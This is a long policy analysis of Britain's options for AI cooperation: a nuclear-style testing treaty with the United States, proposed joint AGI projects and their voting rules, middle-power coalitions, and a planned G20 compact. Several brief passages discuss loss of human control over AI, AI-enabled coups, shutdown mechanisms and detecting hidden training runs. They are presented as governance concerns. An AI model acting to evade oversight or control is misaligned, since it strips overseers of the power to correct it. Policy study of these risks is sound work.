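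In 1958 the two governments owned or controlled nearly everything they promised to share. The McMahon Act had transferred fissionable material and the government's atomic plants to a public commission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with AI, which has developed with little state involvement. The 1958 treaty let a private supplier sell Britain a reactor. An AI treaty can similarly remove legal obstacles to British testing of AI models, but it does not make companies take part. Congress could require developers to cooperate. Otherwise, CAISI could give AISI access through its own agreements with them. Those agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the condition might refuse to work with either institute.

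Britain would also have less to offer under the access clause, since even DeepMind belongs to Google. Its main contribution would be AISI's test results.

AI models also change much faster than treaties. The British government presented the nuclear amendment to Parliament in late July 2024, and members had until 23 October to object. In a similar period in 2026, Anthropic released two new versions of Mythos. A treaty that listed particular models, or set a fixed threshold of computing power, could be out of date before it took effect. The treaty should instead state its purposes and let the institutes update a technical annex. The 2024 amendment set a precedent by allowing the two governments to agree detailed instruments under the main treaty.

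Governments can weigh uranium, and under the 2024 amendment a country that mixes the other's material with its own must keep an equivalent amount before sending any of the mixture to a third country. Model weights cannot be accounted for in this way, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Keeping the model on its developer's servers reduces this risk, but if the partnership ended, Britain would keep only its own test results and the experience of its staff. After 1958, by comparison, it had an American reactor plant. The nuclear treaty helped Britain maintain weapons that it could use independently, whereas the AI treaty would leave it dependent on American models.

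Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate. The 1958 treaty generally limits shared information to defence plans, which works for warhead designs, but the same AI model can repair a bank's software or attack it. A similar rule for AI might stop AISI from telling a bank about a weakness it had found, while a looser one might let commercial secrets reach a developer's competitors. An AI treaty could let AISI use a finding to protect any potential victim but not to help build a rival product. Britain should also reject any clause like the one in the Quebec agreement that let the president decide Britain's share of the commercial benefits.

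The clauses on staff and secrets would need the least change. The restriction on third parties can stay if it has an exception for warnings, and the clause on disputes can stay if its deadlines are short enough for AI. The scope clause needs limits on use that fit civilian software. The access clause depends most on changes in American law. The withdrawal clause works legally, but a year's notice could cover several generations of models, and a government that wanted to stop sooner could refuse access case by case.

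The duty to warn has no counterpart in the 1958 treaty, but it may be the easiest clause to agree because neither government would have to hand over a model. The two governments could adopt it immediately in a memorandum. To secure access, Britain should first seek an exemption for AISI's testers in American law. Congress also had to change the law before the nuclear treaty could work. The AI treaty could then give Britain a commitment in return, although a later Congress could still override that commitment in American law.

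### Five questions for judging any design

The nuclear agreements also suggest five questions to ask of any proposed AI partnership, including those that go well beyond testing.

| Question | Quebec, 1943 | Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Illustrative AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the partners share? | Scientific information, with limits on plant design | Classified information, a reactor plant and fuel | Test access, findings, staff and warnings |
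| Who decides? | A joint committee; each country could veto use of the bomb | Each government decides what it will send | The government with authority over the developer, which must explain a refusal |
| Who pays? | Mostly the United States | Britain pays for what it buys | Each government funds its own institute; developers provide access |
| How do they check compliance? | The committee reviews the work | They consult, but cannot inspect each other | They compare records of tests and warnings |
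| What happens when one leaves? | The text has no exit clause | Information exchange can end at fixed points | Access ends after a year; secrets stay protected |

How costs are divided affects who makes the decisions. The Quebec Agreement explicitly gave the United States control of the commercial benefits on the grounds that it was bearing more of the expense. Developers that provide free access to their models may likewise expect some say over how AISI uses them, so Britain might be wise to pay for the computing power AISI's tests require.

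Checking compliance is the weakest part of the nuclear model. Britain could not easily tell whether American officials were withholding something useful, and it would have the same difficulty with unreleased AI models. Every three months, CAISI could give AISI a confidential list of the models it had tested and the date it received each one. AISI would then know which models CAISI had tested and it had not, but it would still not know about models that developers had shown to neither institute.

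## Joint AI projects and tiers of membership

Under some proposals, allies would build frontier AI together, instead of only testing American models or exchanging warnings about them. Britain would probably get earlier and fuller access to advanced AI than it has now, but it might pay billions of pounds for a vote that seldom affected decisions, or for no vote. No government had adopted any of these plans by early December 2026, and the leading models still came from competing companies.

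### What the allies would build

Belfield (2024) proposes the most gradual plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would form a partnership. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as the Netherlands and France. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips, build one large cluster of computers and train a frontier model on it. If this pilot succeeded, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two.

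Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with money from several allies. The programme had three tiers of membership, reflecting how much each ally paid, how much technology it received and how early it got access. It also became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield considers CERN, the European physics laboratory, a poorer model because its research has little military use, so it can admit rival states.

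Forethought has a more ambitious plan, which MacAskill (2026) also published as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four others that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan matters more to that supply than any of them, but the plan excludes it from the founders so that China might be willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission for any other run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

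In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner suggests that the merged American laboratories could form a joint venture that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain would join an inner alliance because of DeepMind, Japan and South Korea because of chips, and other NATO members because of their industry. He compares this alliance to the secret Quebec Agreement. The alliance would share the civilian benefits with a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to attack them with superintelligence. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects of their own.

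Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of cooperation but no joint push for AGI. Britain and the United States would start the inner circle, a small defensive group that would train some models to be as harmful as possible to learn how to detect and counter them. China could join the second circle, the suppliers' group, if it set up a testing institute. The outermost circle would share scientific findings with everyone, as the International Scientific Report on AI safety, which has a panel from 30 countries, already does. Zelikow and colleagues call the inner circle's work a "base camp" and leave open whether governments should then try to reach the AGI "summit".

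### Money, location and access

In 2024, Belfield expected the best clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than almost any company could risk. Allies could share the debt, and companies would contribute because they expected profits. Belfield acknowledges that this reason to merge is weaker if better methods let developers train strong models with fewer chips.

Members of the project Forethought proposes would pay in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. If those eight split their 15% equally, Britain would hold just under 1.9%. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and Britain's share of that would be almost $19 billion. The British government has put less than a twentieth of that amount into its Sovereign AI Fund.

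Belfield would put all the computers in the United States and have American agencies guard them. Training a model across several countries is slower, and one site is easier to protect and inspect. Forethought would put half of the computing power in other founding countries. This would cost more to run, but the allies would still have that half if the US government seized the rest.

Both plans call for security strong enough to stop other states from stealing the models. According to Belfield, staff would have to answer questions about their finances and sex lives, accept limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Many American government sites employ only US citizens, so Britain would need an exception to send anyone. These rules would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their work.

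The partners in Belfield's proposed project could use its finished models over the internet, or approved organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights. A British copy would be valuable because Britain could keep running it after a quarrel with Washington. But Belfield also suggests chips that stop working unless another party keeps sending digital approval. If Washington sent the approvals, it could switch off the British copy, so Britain would need to control the approvals for any computers on its own territory.

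Belfield's partnership would rely on three other institutions to stop outsiders from running dangerous projects. National regulators would review large training runs before they began. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each country's rules were good enough. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. All three could exist without a joint project, and Britain might find them more useful than a small stake in one.

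The table applies the five questions from the nuclear agreements to each plan. The plans mostly leave exit terms open, so the last row gives the likely result.

| Question | Belfield | Forethought | Aschenbrenner's inner alliance | Zelikow and colleagues' inner circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the partners share? | Chips, money and access to models | Money, profits and control of the weights | Researchers, chips and industry | Threat assessments and defences |
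| Who decides? | The United States, after consulting allies | Shareholding countries, by weighted vote | One chain of command under the US government | A joint body assesses threats; each country regulates its own companies |
| Who pays? | Governments and companies | Members, in proportion to their shares | Mostly the US Congress | Governments, with much of the work done by companies |
| How do they check compliance? | Data centre audits and chip tracking | Oversight of large training runs | Vetting and monitoring of staff | Government experts check companies' tests |
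| What happens when one leaves? | It loses new models but may keep an old copy | It loses its votes and its access to advanced chips | It loses access to the American sites | It keeps its own institute and staff |

Aschenbrenner hopes allies would provide "helpful checks and balances", but he wants a single chain of command and gives them no power over it. Belfield says more candidly that allies could complain or leave, but the US government would make the decisions.

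### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought took its proposed voting system from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of a technology it could have developed alone.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each country's votes depended on how much it expected to use the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1% of the total. Its share could fall as other countries joined, but never below 50.5%. COMSAT, an American company created under an act of Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

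However, on 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could not get without some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and some other matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

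The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat. By then the network had covered the whole world for four years, so sharing control had not prevented quick results.

Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' position when they renegotiated. A country that controlled AGI might instead get further ahead every month. Britain should therefore insist on its most important safeguards at the start and give very little weight to any promise of better terms later.

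### When Britain's vote would matter

In this invented example, a joint project has six members: the United States with 40% of the votes, Britain and Japan with 15% each, and Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea with 10% each. Britain's vote decides the result only if a proposal would pass with British support and fail without it. The other five members can divide into supporters and opponents in 32 ways, and the table shows how many of these would make Britain's vote decisive. In the last column, the American share rises to 52% and every other share falls by a fifth.

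| Voting rule | US 40%, Britain 15% | US 52%, Britain 12% |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| More than half, with an American veto | 4 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Two-thirds | 7 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Two-thirds, with an American veto | 7 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

Under a simple majority with the first set of shares, Britain's 15% can decide the result in five cases. In the first, only the United States supports a proposal, and Britain can raise the support from 40% to 55%. In the next three, the United States has the support of just one of the three smallest members. In the fifth, the other four members, who have 45%, all want something that the United States opposes, and Britain's vote would let them overrule Washington. An American veto removes the fifth case.

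Britain's vote matters more often under a two-thirds rule because the United States needs more partners. For example, the United States and Japan together have 55% of the votes, so they would need Britain or two of the smaller members. But the other five members have only 60% between them, so the United States can already block any proposal and would gain no power from a formal veto.

Forethought proposes a simple majority for most decisions. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could win these alone, so Britain's vote would never affect them. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would have 67%, barely enough, so Britain could block a proposal with its 1.9% if none of the countries that joined later supported it. Britain would lose that power if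 the United States could get about 1.5% of the votes from those countries.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder counts equally, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. This would protect Britain much better than a slightly larger share of the votes. The draft treaty omits this requirement, and Britain should not sign without it.

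The 32 cases are not equally likely, because Britain and the United States often agree. A deciding vote would give Britain little influence if the United States could always count on that vote.

### One Western project or several

All of this assumes that a joint project is a good idea. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), which compares the effects of one project and several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

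A merger would end most of the race between Western companies, which is the best argument for it. But regulation could also slow that race, and competitors do some good by looking for faults in each other's models. Merging could even speed up dangerous work. Suppose three companies have the same number of chips, and each would need nine months to train a certain model. If chips were the only limit, a merged project could train it in three. It might spend the other six months on safety tests, or it might start on a more powerful model. Forethought accepts that its plan would bring AGI sooner, but thinks being able to stop at a critical moment justifies this. Bureaucracy, however, could make a merged project slower than the companies it replaced.

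China might respond to a joint project by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects that could upset the balance of power, and a single Western project would be an obvious target. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. Belfield replies that an allied project would alarm China less than an American one, because Washington could not easily plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing. The partners could also show China some of their training plans and test results. Belfield's argument is plausible only if the allies have their own people inside the project.

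A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large staff would give spies more people to recruit. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies.

The strongest objection is that a single project concentrates power, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Customers would also have worse access to advanced AI if nobody competed to sell it to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if progress were fast enough, the first successful project might become a world government in practice. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that would stop a single project from ignoring its overseers once it was powerful enough.

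They conclude tentatively that one Western project would probably be worse than several, but stress that nobody should be confident either way. Their view depends partly on their estimate that the risk of humans losing control of AI is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would care more about being able to stop and less about who was in charge. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project, although he shares the worry about power. Belfield, relying on judgement rather than measurement, ranks an allied project ahead of private and purely national ones on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility.

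There are options in between. A central project could train the basic models and test their safety, then let competing companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could continue to develop AI but need a public body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second option would allow governments to slow a race without giving one organisation control of the technology. It would also suit Britain better, because AISI could help with the testing at a small fraction of the cost of a joint project.

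### Whether Washington and the companies would agree

The United States had political reasons to share its satellites. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the chips. Belfield thinks the allies could use this to demand a place in an American project, and could threaten to build their own if the United States refused. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) takes this idea further. But Belfield doubts that the threat would be very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American forces to protect them from China.

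Britain can offer mainly researchers and intelligence, and the United States already benefits from both. Money is a better offer, but American companies have found plenty of private investors. Unless the US government's costs rise sharply or its leaders become much more worried about AI, it has little reason to give Britain a vote.

Companies may resist because they would lose control of their most valuable product. Buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would lead to years of lawsuits. Belfield would instead let companies share the profits, while gradually reserving the newest chips for the partnership. Joining would hardly be voluntary, since a company without new chips could not stay at the frontier. Forethought would let the largest companies buy non-voting shares in its project.

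OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. At about the same time, an OpenAI official said that a government contract would not oblige the company to hand over an AGI. "We control which models we deploy," she wrote, in an exchange reported by SoylentNews.

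### What would have to change

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have done much better than his forecasts about governments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his record up to May 2026, found that the American laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. President Trump borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project for the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which put the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science, but the mission did not take over any company. The government had still not taken over the AI companies at the end of October 2026, when Ackerman (2026) called for it to do so in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Aschenbrenner's deadline is 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right.

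The US government has nevertheless become more involved in the industry. It threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets it force companies to put government orders first. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually starts with measures like these rather than outright seizure. But these measures give allies no role, and a government that owned part of OpenAI might be even less willing to share the company's models with Britain.

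Congress would have to provide money and probably change the law before any of the joint projects could begin, and the companies would have to accept limits on their training runs. American rules on foreigners would also have to change, because a joint project could not work under an export-control order like the one of June 2026. MacAskill thinks all this is much more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly. He does not expect them to, but wants detailed plans to be ready in case a crisis changes their minds.

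The inner circle that Zelikow and colleagues propose needs the fewest of these changes, because it would build on two institutes that already work together. It would still need more staff and money, especially at CAISI, and reliable access to American models. Verification methods would be another good subject for a first joint project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* lists Britain's Safeguarded AI programme as an existing source of expertise, and notes that even the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in 1988 to test ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. Britain could propose a similar trial in which each country tries to detect a hidden training run in the other's data centres. The trial would cost far less than a share in an AGI project, and any larger agreement would need its results.

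## Middle-power coalitions and Britain's plan for a global compact

Middle powers are states such as Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan that have real AI capacity but far less than the United States or China. Several of them began working together on AI safety in 2026, mostly through declarations with no legal force. Prime Minister Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its leaders in November 2027. The compact has no published text yet, and Washington opposes new international bodies to govern AI.

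### Three roles for Britain

As a close ally of Washington, Britain would prioritise access to American models, intelligence and military technology, and would avoid public arguments about regulation. In a middle-power coalition, it would pool money, researchers and bargaining power with countries in a similar position, so that a single American decision did less harm to each of them. As a broker, it would try to get governments that distrust each other to agree on a text, which usually means asking for less than a coalition would.

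Burnham tried all three in the autumn of 2026. In September he pitched Britain as an honest broker at the United Nations, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same day he announced the military AI partnership with the United States, citing it as a sign of Britain's ambition to lead on AI (The Business Times, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). In November his government agreed to explore AI cooperation with Norway, and he joined an AI safety meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron had called.

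Britain can easily be both a US ally and a member of a coalition that works on testing methods. It is useful to other middle powers in large part because AISI has experience with American models. The two roles conflict only if the coalition sets conditions that American companies dislike or tries to buy less from them.

Mediating between the United States and China is harder to combine with the alliance. China might value even a mediator allied with the United States if it could deliver American concessions. But Britain needed weeks of lobbying to recover its own access to American models, so China has little reason to think it could deliver much. The United States and China also have a direct channel for talks on AI. Britain is better placed to mediate between the United States and the middle powers, which want more international oversight than Washington does.

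### Agreements with other middle powers

In April 2026 Britain planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. There are also proposals for AI partnerships with Canada and the European Union.

A partnership with Canada would build on agreements from December 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*, the two governments agreed to swap AI tools for public services, link their supercomputing centres and set up a research network on semiconductors. Britain put £1.16 million into the network, enough to buy about 13 chips at the Loughton data centre's cost per chip.

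The agreement with Norway is broader. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers joint development of military AI by the British taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. It also covers hosting public computing and exchanges between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart about what advanced models can do. The ministers committed only to "explore" these areas.

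Unlike Canada or Norway, the European Union could offer an existing law on AI and a market that American companies want to keep. Britain could offer testing, since AISI tested Mythos 5 before its launch, whereas the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to it. One obstacle is a proposed European rule on "sovereign" cloud services that could shut out British suppliers.

All these partnerships are limited by what AISI can share. Companies let it test unreleased models on conditions that protect their secrets, so it can teach Norwegian or Canadian officials how to test a model but often cannot tell them what it found in one. The partners would gain more by asking for access together, because a developer that can quietly refuse one government would find it harder to refuse six that were all customers.

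### Whether middle powers could build a frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that such states could build frontier models together. The easiest part of the proposal to check is the cost of computing power. The Loughton project's planned cost works out to roughly £87,000 per chip, including the building. The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that training takes 100 days.

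| Size of training run | Chips needed | Cost of the data centre | Share for each of four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | £1 billion | £250 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116,000 | £10 billion | £2.5 billion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.2 million | £100 billion | £25 billion |

Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP for outside runs roughly marks the frontier. Britain, France, Germany and Canada could each find £2.5 billion over several years, and Britain's existing public computing programme is worth more than half that. The Blueprint's claim is therefore plausible as far as the computing cost of a single model is concerned.

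Staying at the frontier would cost far more. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. The next generation of models may need several times as much computing power, and Forethought expects a training run to eventually cost $1 trillion. American companies can raise such sums because investors expect profits, whereas a public project would have to seek funding from four parliaments every year.

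Talent is less of a problem at first. London has DeepMind's researchers, and France and Canada have their own model developers, Mistral AI and Cohere. But the project would have to hire people away from companies that can pay more than government pay scales allow, which would be difficult.

The coalition would also have to buy its chips from Nvidia, with Washington's permission. If it included the Netherlands and Japan, it could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if Washington refused. Withholding the equipment would hurt everyone involved, since Nvidia's chips depend on it too, but the threat might make a refusal less likely.

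A more modest project makes more sense. A model somewhat behind the frontier could serve as a fallback for public services and give AISI a capable system of its own to help it examine other models. Even the £1 billion version would cost about 15 times AISI's annual budget, so ministers would need to show that spending the money on extra testers would not achieve more.

### The September call and the Paris declaration

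The Finnish and Norwegian governments launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. It had 22 signatures that day but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Some reports, including DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, mistakenly counted 22 countries.

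The signatories want mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not define those thresholds and is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but told Politico that he would consider a body outside the UN so that nobody would reject it just because the UN was involved.

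Britain, the United States, China and France did not sign. According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), Burnham preferred to develop standards through the G20, and some absent governments may have wanted to lead their own initiative. That would fit what France did seven weeks later.

Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcement is a fair response to incidents like the Australian breaches, although prosecutors might struggle to prove intent. It does less to address a dangerous model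 before any law has been broken.

The text from Macron's meeting on 9 November is more detailed. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

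Official sources disagree about whether Britain signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among nine governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six, without Britain, but adds that the declaration is still open to new signatures. Britain probably joined after the Canadian list was published. If so, it has signed a text on frontier AI that the US government would not sign.

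### What Burnham proposes

When Keir Starmer confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host the 2027 G20 summit, the theme was economic growth (UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*). By 30 November 2026, Burnham was telling MPs that the main goal of Britain's G20 year would be controlling AI. AISI had advised him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was not certain of this (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). A cyberattack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

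The compact would have four elements, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls "guardrails". Negotiators would still have much to settle on each.

| Guardrail | What negotiators would have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer proves that it can stop a model, and whether this covers models it uses only internally |
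| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents count, and how soon a company must report them |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see |
| AI is a force for good, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether this would justify export controls |

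China would probably accept the last guardrail only if it did not endorse American chip controls. Burnham's team included the benefits of AI partly to keep the plan from dwelling only on catastrophe, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. It adds that Burnham and his staff were still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work. An unnamed Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

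The timetable is as follows:

- December 2026: AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States.
- December 2026 to March 2027: the leaders' negotiators, known as sherpas, hold the early meetings that usually settle what a summit will try to agree.
- 27–28 November 2027: the leaders meet in Manchester.

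Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between his appearance before MPs and the Manchester summit.

Some officials therefore want governments to agree technical standards first, which AI companies could largely police themselves, and to leave a formal agreement on regulation until later. Governments could start on the standards before Manchester. But Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years. In 2027, governments might be able to agree only on a short list of tests that several institutes already run.

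### Whether the G20 is the right place

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to write principles that each country then applied itself (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). When Britain last hosted the G20 leaders, in 2009, they pledged $1.1 trillion to support the world economy. G20 members produce 85% of the world's output (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*), and they include almost every country that matters to frontier AI.

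The comparison has a weakness. In 2008 the United States was in the middle of the crisis and hosted the first leaders' summit, whereas in September 2026 it used its G20 presidency to argue for less regulation. All the members endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami, so Burnham may endorse them at the same summit where he starts canvassing for his compact.

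He could do both consistently, as long as the compact relied on existing institutes such as AISI. A new international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with the principles, and American negotiators would certainly say so. Australia, Canada and Germany supported the Carolina Principles and then, within weeks, the Finnish and Norwegian call to explore a new institution. Governments evidently find it easy to sign non-binding texts with differing aims, so their signatures are limited evidence of what they support.

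Burnham can expect little from Miami itself. The programme is not expected to include a separate session on AI, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate, because Trump has invited Russia. British officials plan to raise the four guardrails in private meetings instead.

### Whether closeness to Washington helps

The case for staying close to the United States rests partly on AISI, whose help other governments want largely because it has tested the best American models. Without access to those models, AISI would still be a good laboratory, but it would have much less to test. It recovered its access in October after a British minister lobbied for it, and a country with weaker ties to Washington might have waited longer. A compact could also do little about the most advanced models without American cooperation, which Britain is more likely to win by persuasion than by leading a group of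 critics.

The opposing case is that closeness did not stop Washington from cutting Britain off, and lobbying only restored what AISI had before. Loyalty may also reduce Britain's influence elsewhere. The prime minister announced an AI defence partnership with the Pentagon while offering to mediate, so Chinese officials are unlikely to see a neutral chairman. Middle powers may wonder whether Britain would weaken the compact to please Trump.

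The events of that autumn suggest that the conflict is milder than either side fears. Burnham called for global standards in September, and Trump publicly dismissed the idea, yet AISI's access returned within three weeks. Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but all three signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). There is no sign that Washington punished any of the three for signing, so Britain could probably have signed too.

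There is also little evidence that Britain has lost credibility among middle powers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he would be very happy to see Britain's G20 presidency take up the subject. Britain can therefore work closely with American testers and still sign declarations that the White House dislikes, though it may have to give up its claim to be an honest broker with China. Tariffs are the main uncertainty, since Trump has threatened them over British tax policy and could do so again if a compact imposed real costs on American companies.

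### A compact without the United States

The G20 normally decides by consensus, but in Johannesburg in 2025 its members adopted a declaration without the United States, which stayed away. If the United States refused to sign in Manchester, the other members could again adopt a declaration without it, or Britain could make a separate agreement with willing countries. One person familiar with the government's discussions described the approach to Politico as almost a "coalition of the willing".

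The table applies the five questions from the nuclear agreements to such a compact. The answers are illustrative.

| Question | Compact without the United States |
|---|---|
| What do the partners share? | Testing methods, incident reports and findings that are not sensitive, but no models |
| Who decides? | Members agree standards together, and each government applies them at home |
| Who pays? | Each government funds its own testers, and richer members help the rest |
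| How do they check compliance? | Independent experts test models where the developer agrees or national law requires it |
| What happens when one leaves? | It stops receiving confidential reports but can still use the published standards |

Letting each government apply the standards at home would suit Japan, whose prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). It would also make the compact uneven, because some members would turn the standards into law and others would recommend them.

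Compliance is the compact's weakest point. Most of the leading models would be in a country that had not signed, and no member could inspect a training run there. American companies could still join on their own, as four did in Paris. Their membership would be useful for incident reports. Under a compact, OpenAI could have promised to tell a named Australian official about its breaches within three days of discovering them, instead of weeks later. But companies that join voluntarily can leave, and the White House could ask them to hold back, as it did in September.

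Members could put more pressure on companies by buying only from developers that accept independent tests. This might work for models on general sale, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 or the experimental model behind the Australian website breach, because members could not buy either one. The compact might therefore be unable to reach the models that most need checking.

If China joined the compact and the United States did not, Britain would be exchanging safety information with its ally's main rival. Sharing published standards and warnings about attacks would do little harm, but sharing methods for finding software flaws could help Chinese hackers. The compact would need a public tier for all members and a confidential tier for countries that could protect the information, and China would probably object to being limited to the public tier.

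Britain could leave room for Washington to join later by keeping one part of the compact narrow. Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September that governments start with commitments every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. The United States and China might sign such a ban even if they rejected the rest of the compact. It would achieve much less than Burnham's aim of human control at every level of AI development, but negotiators could finish it before November 2027.
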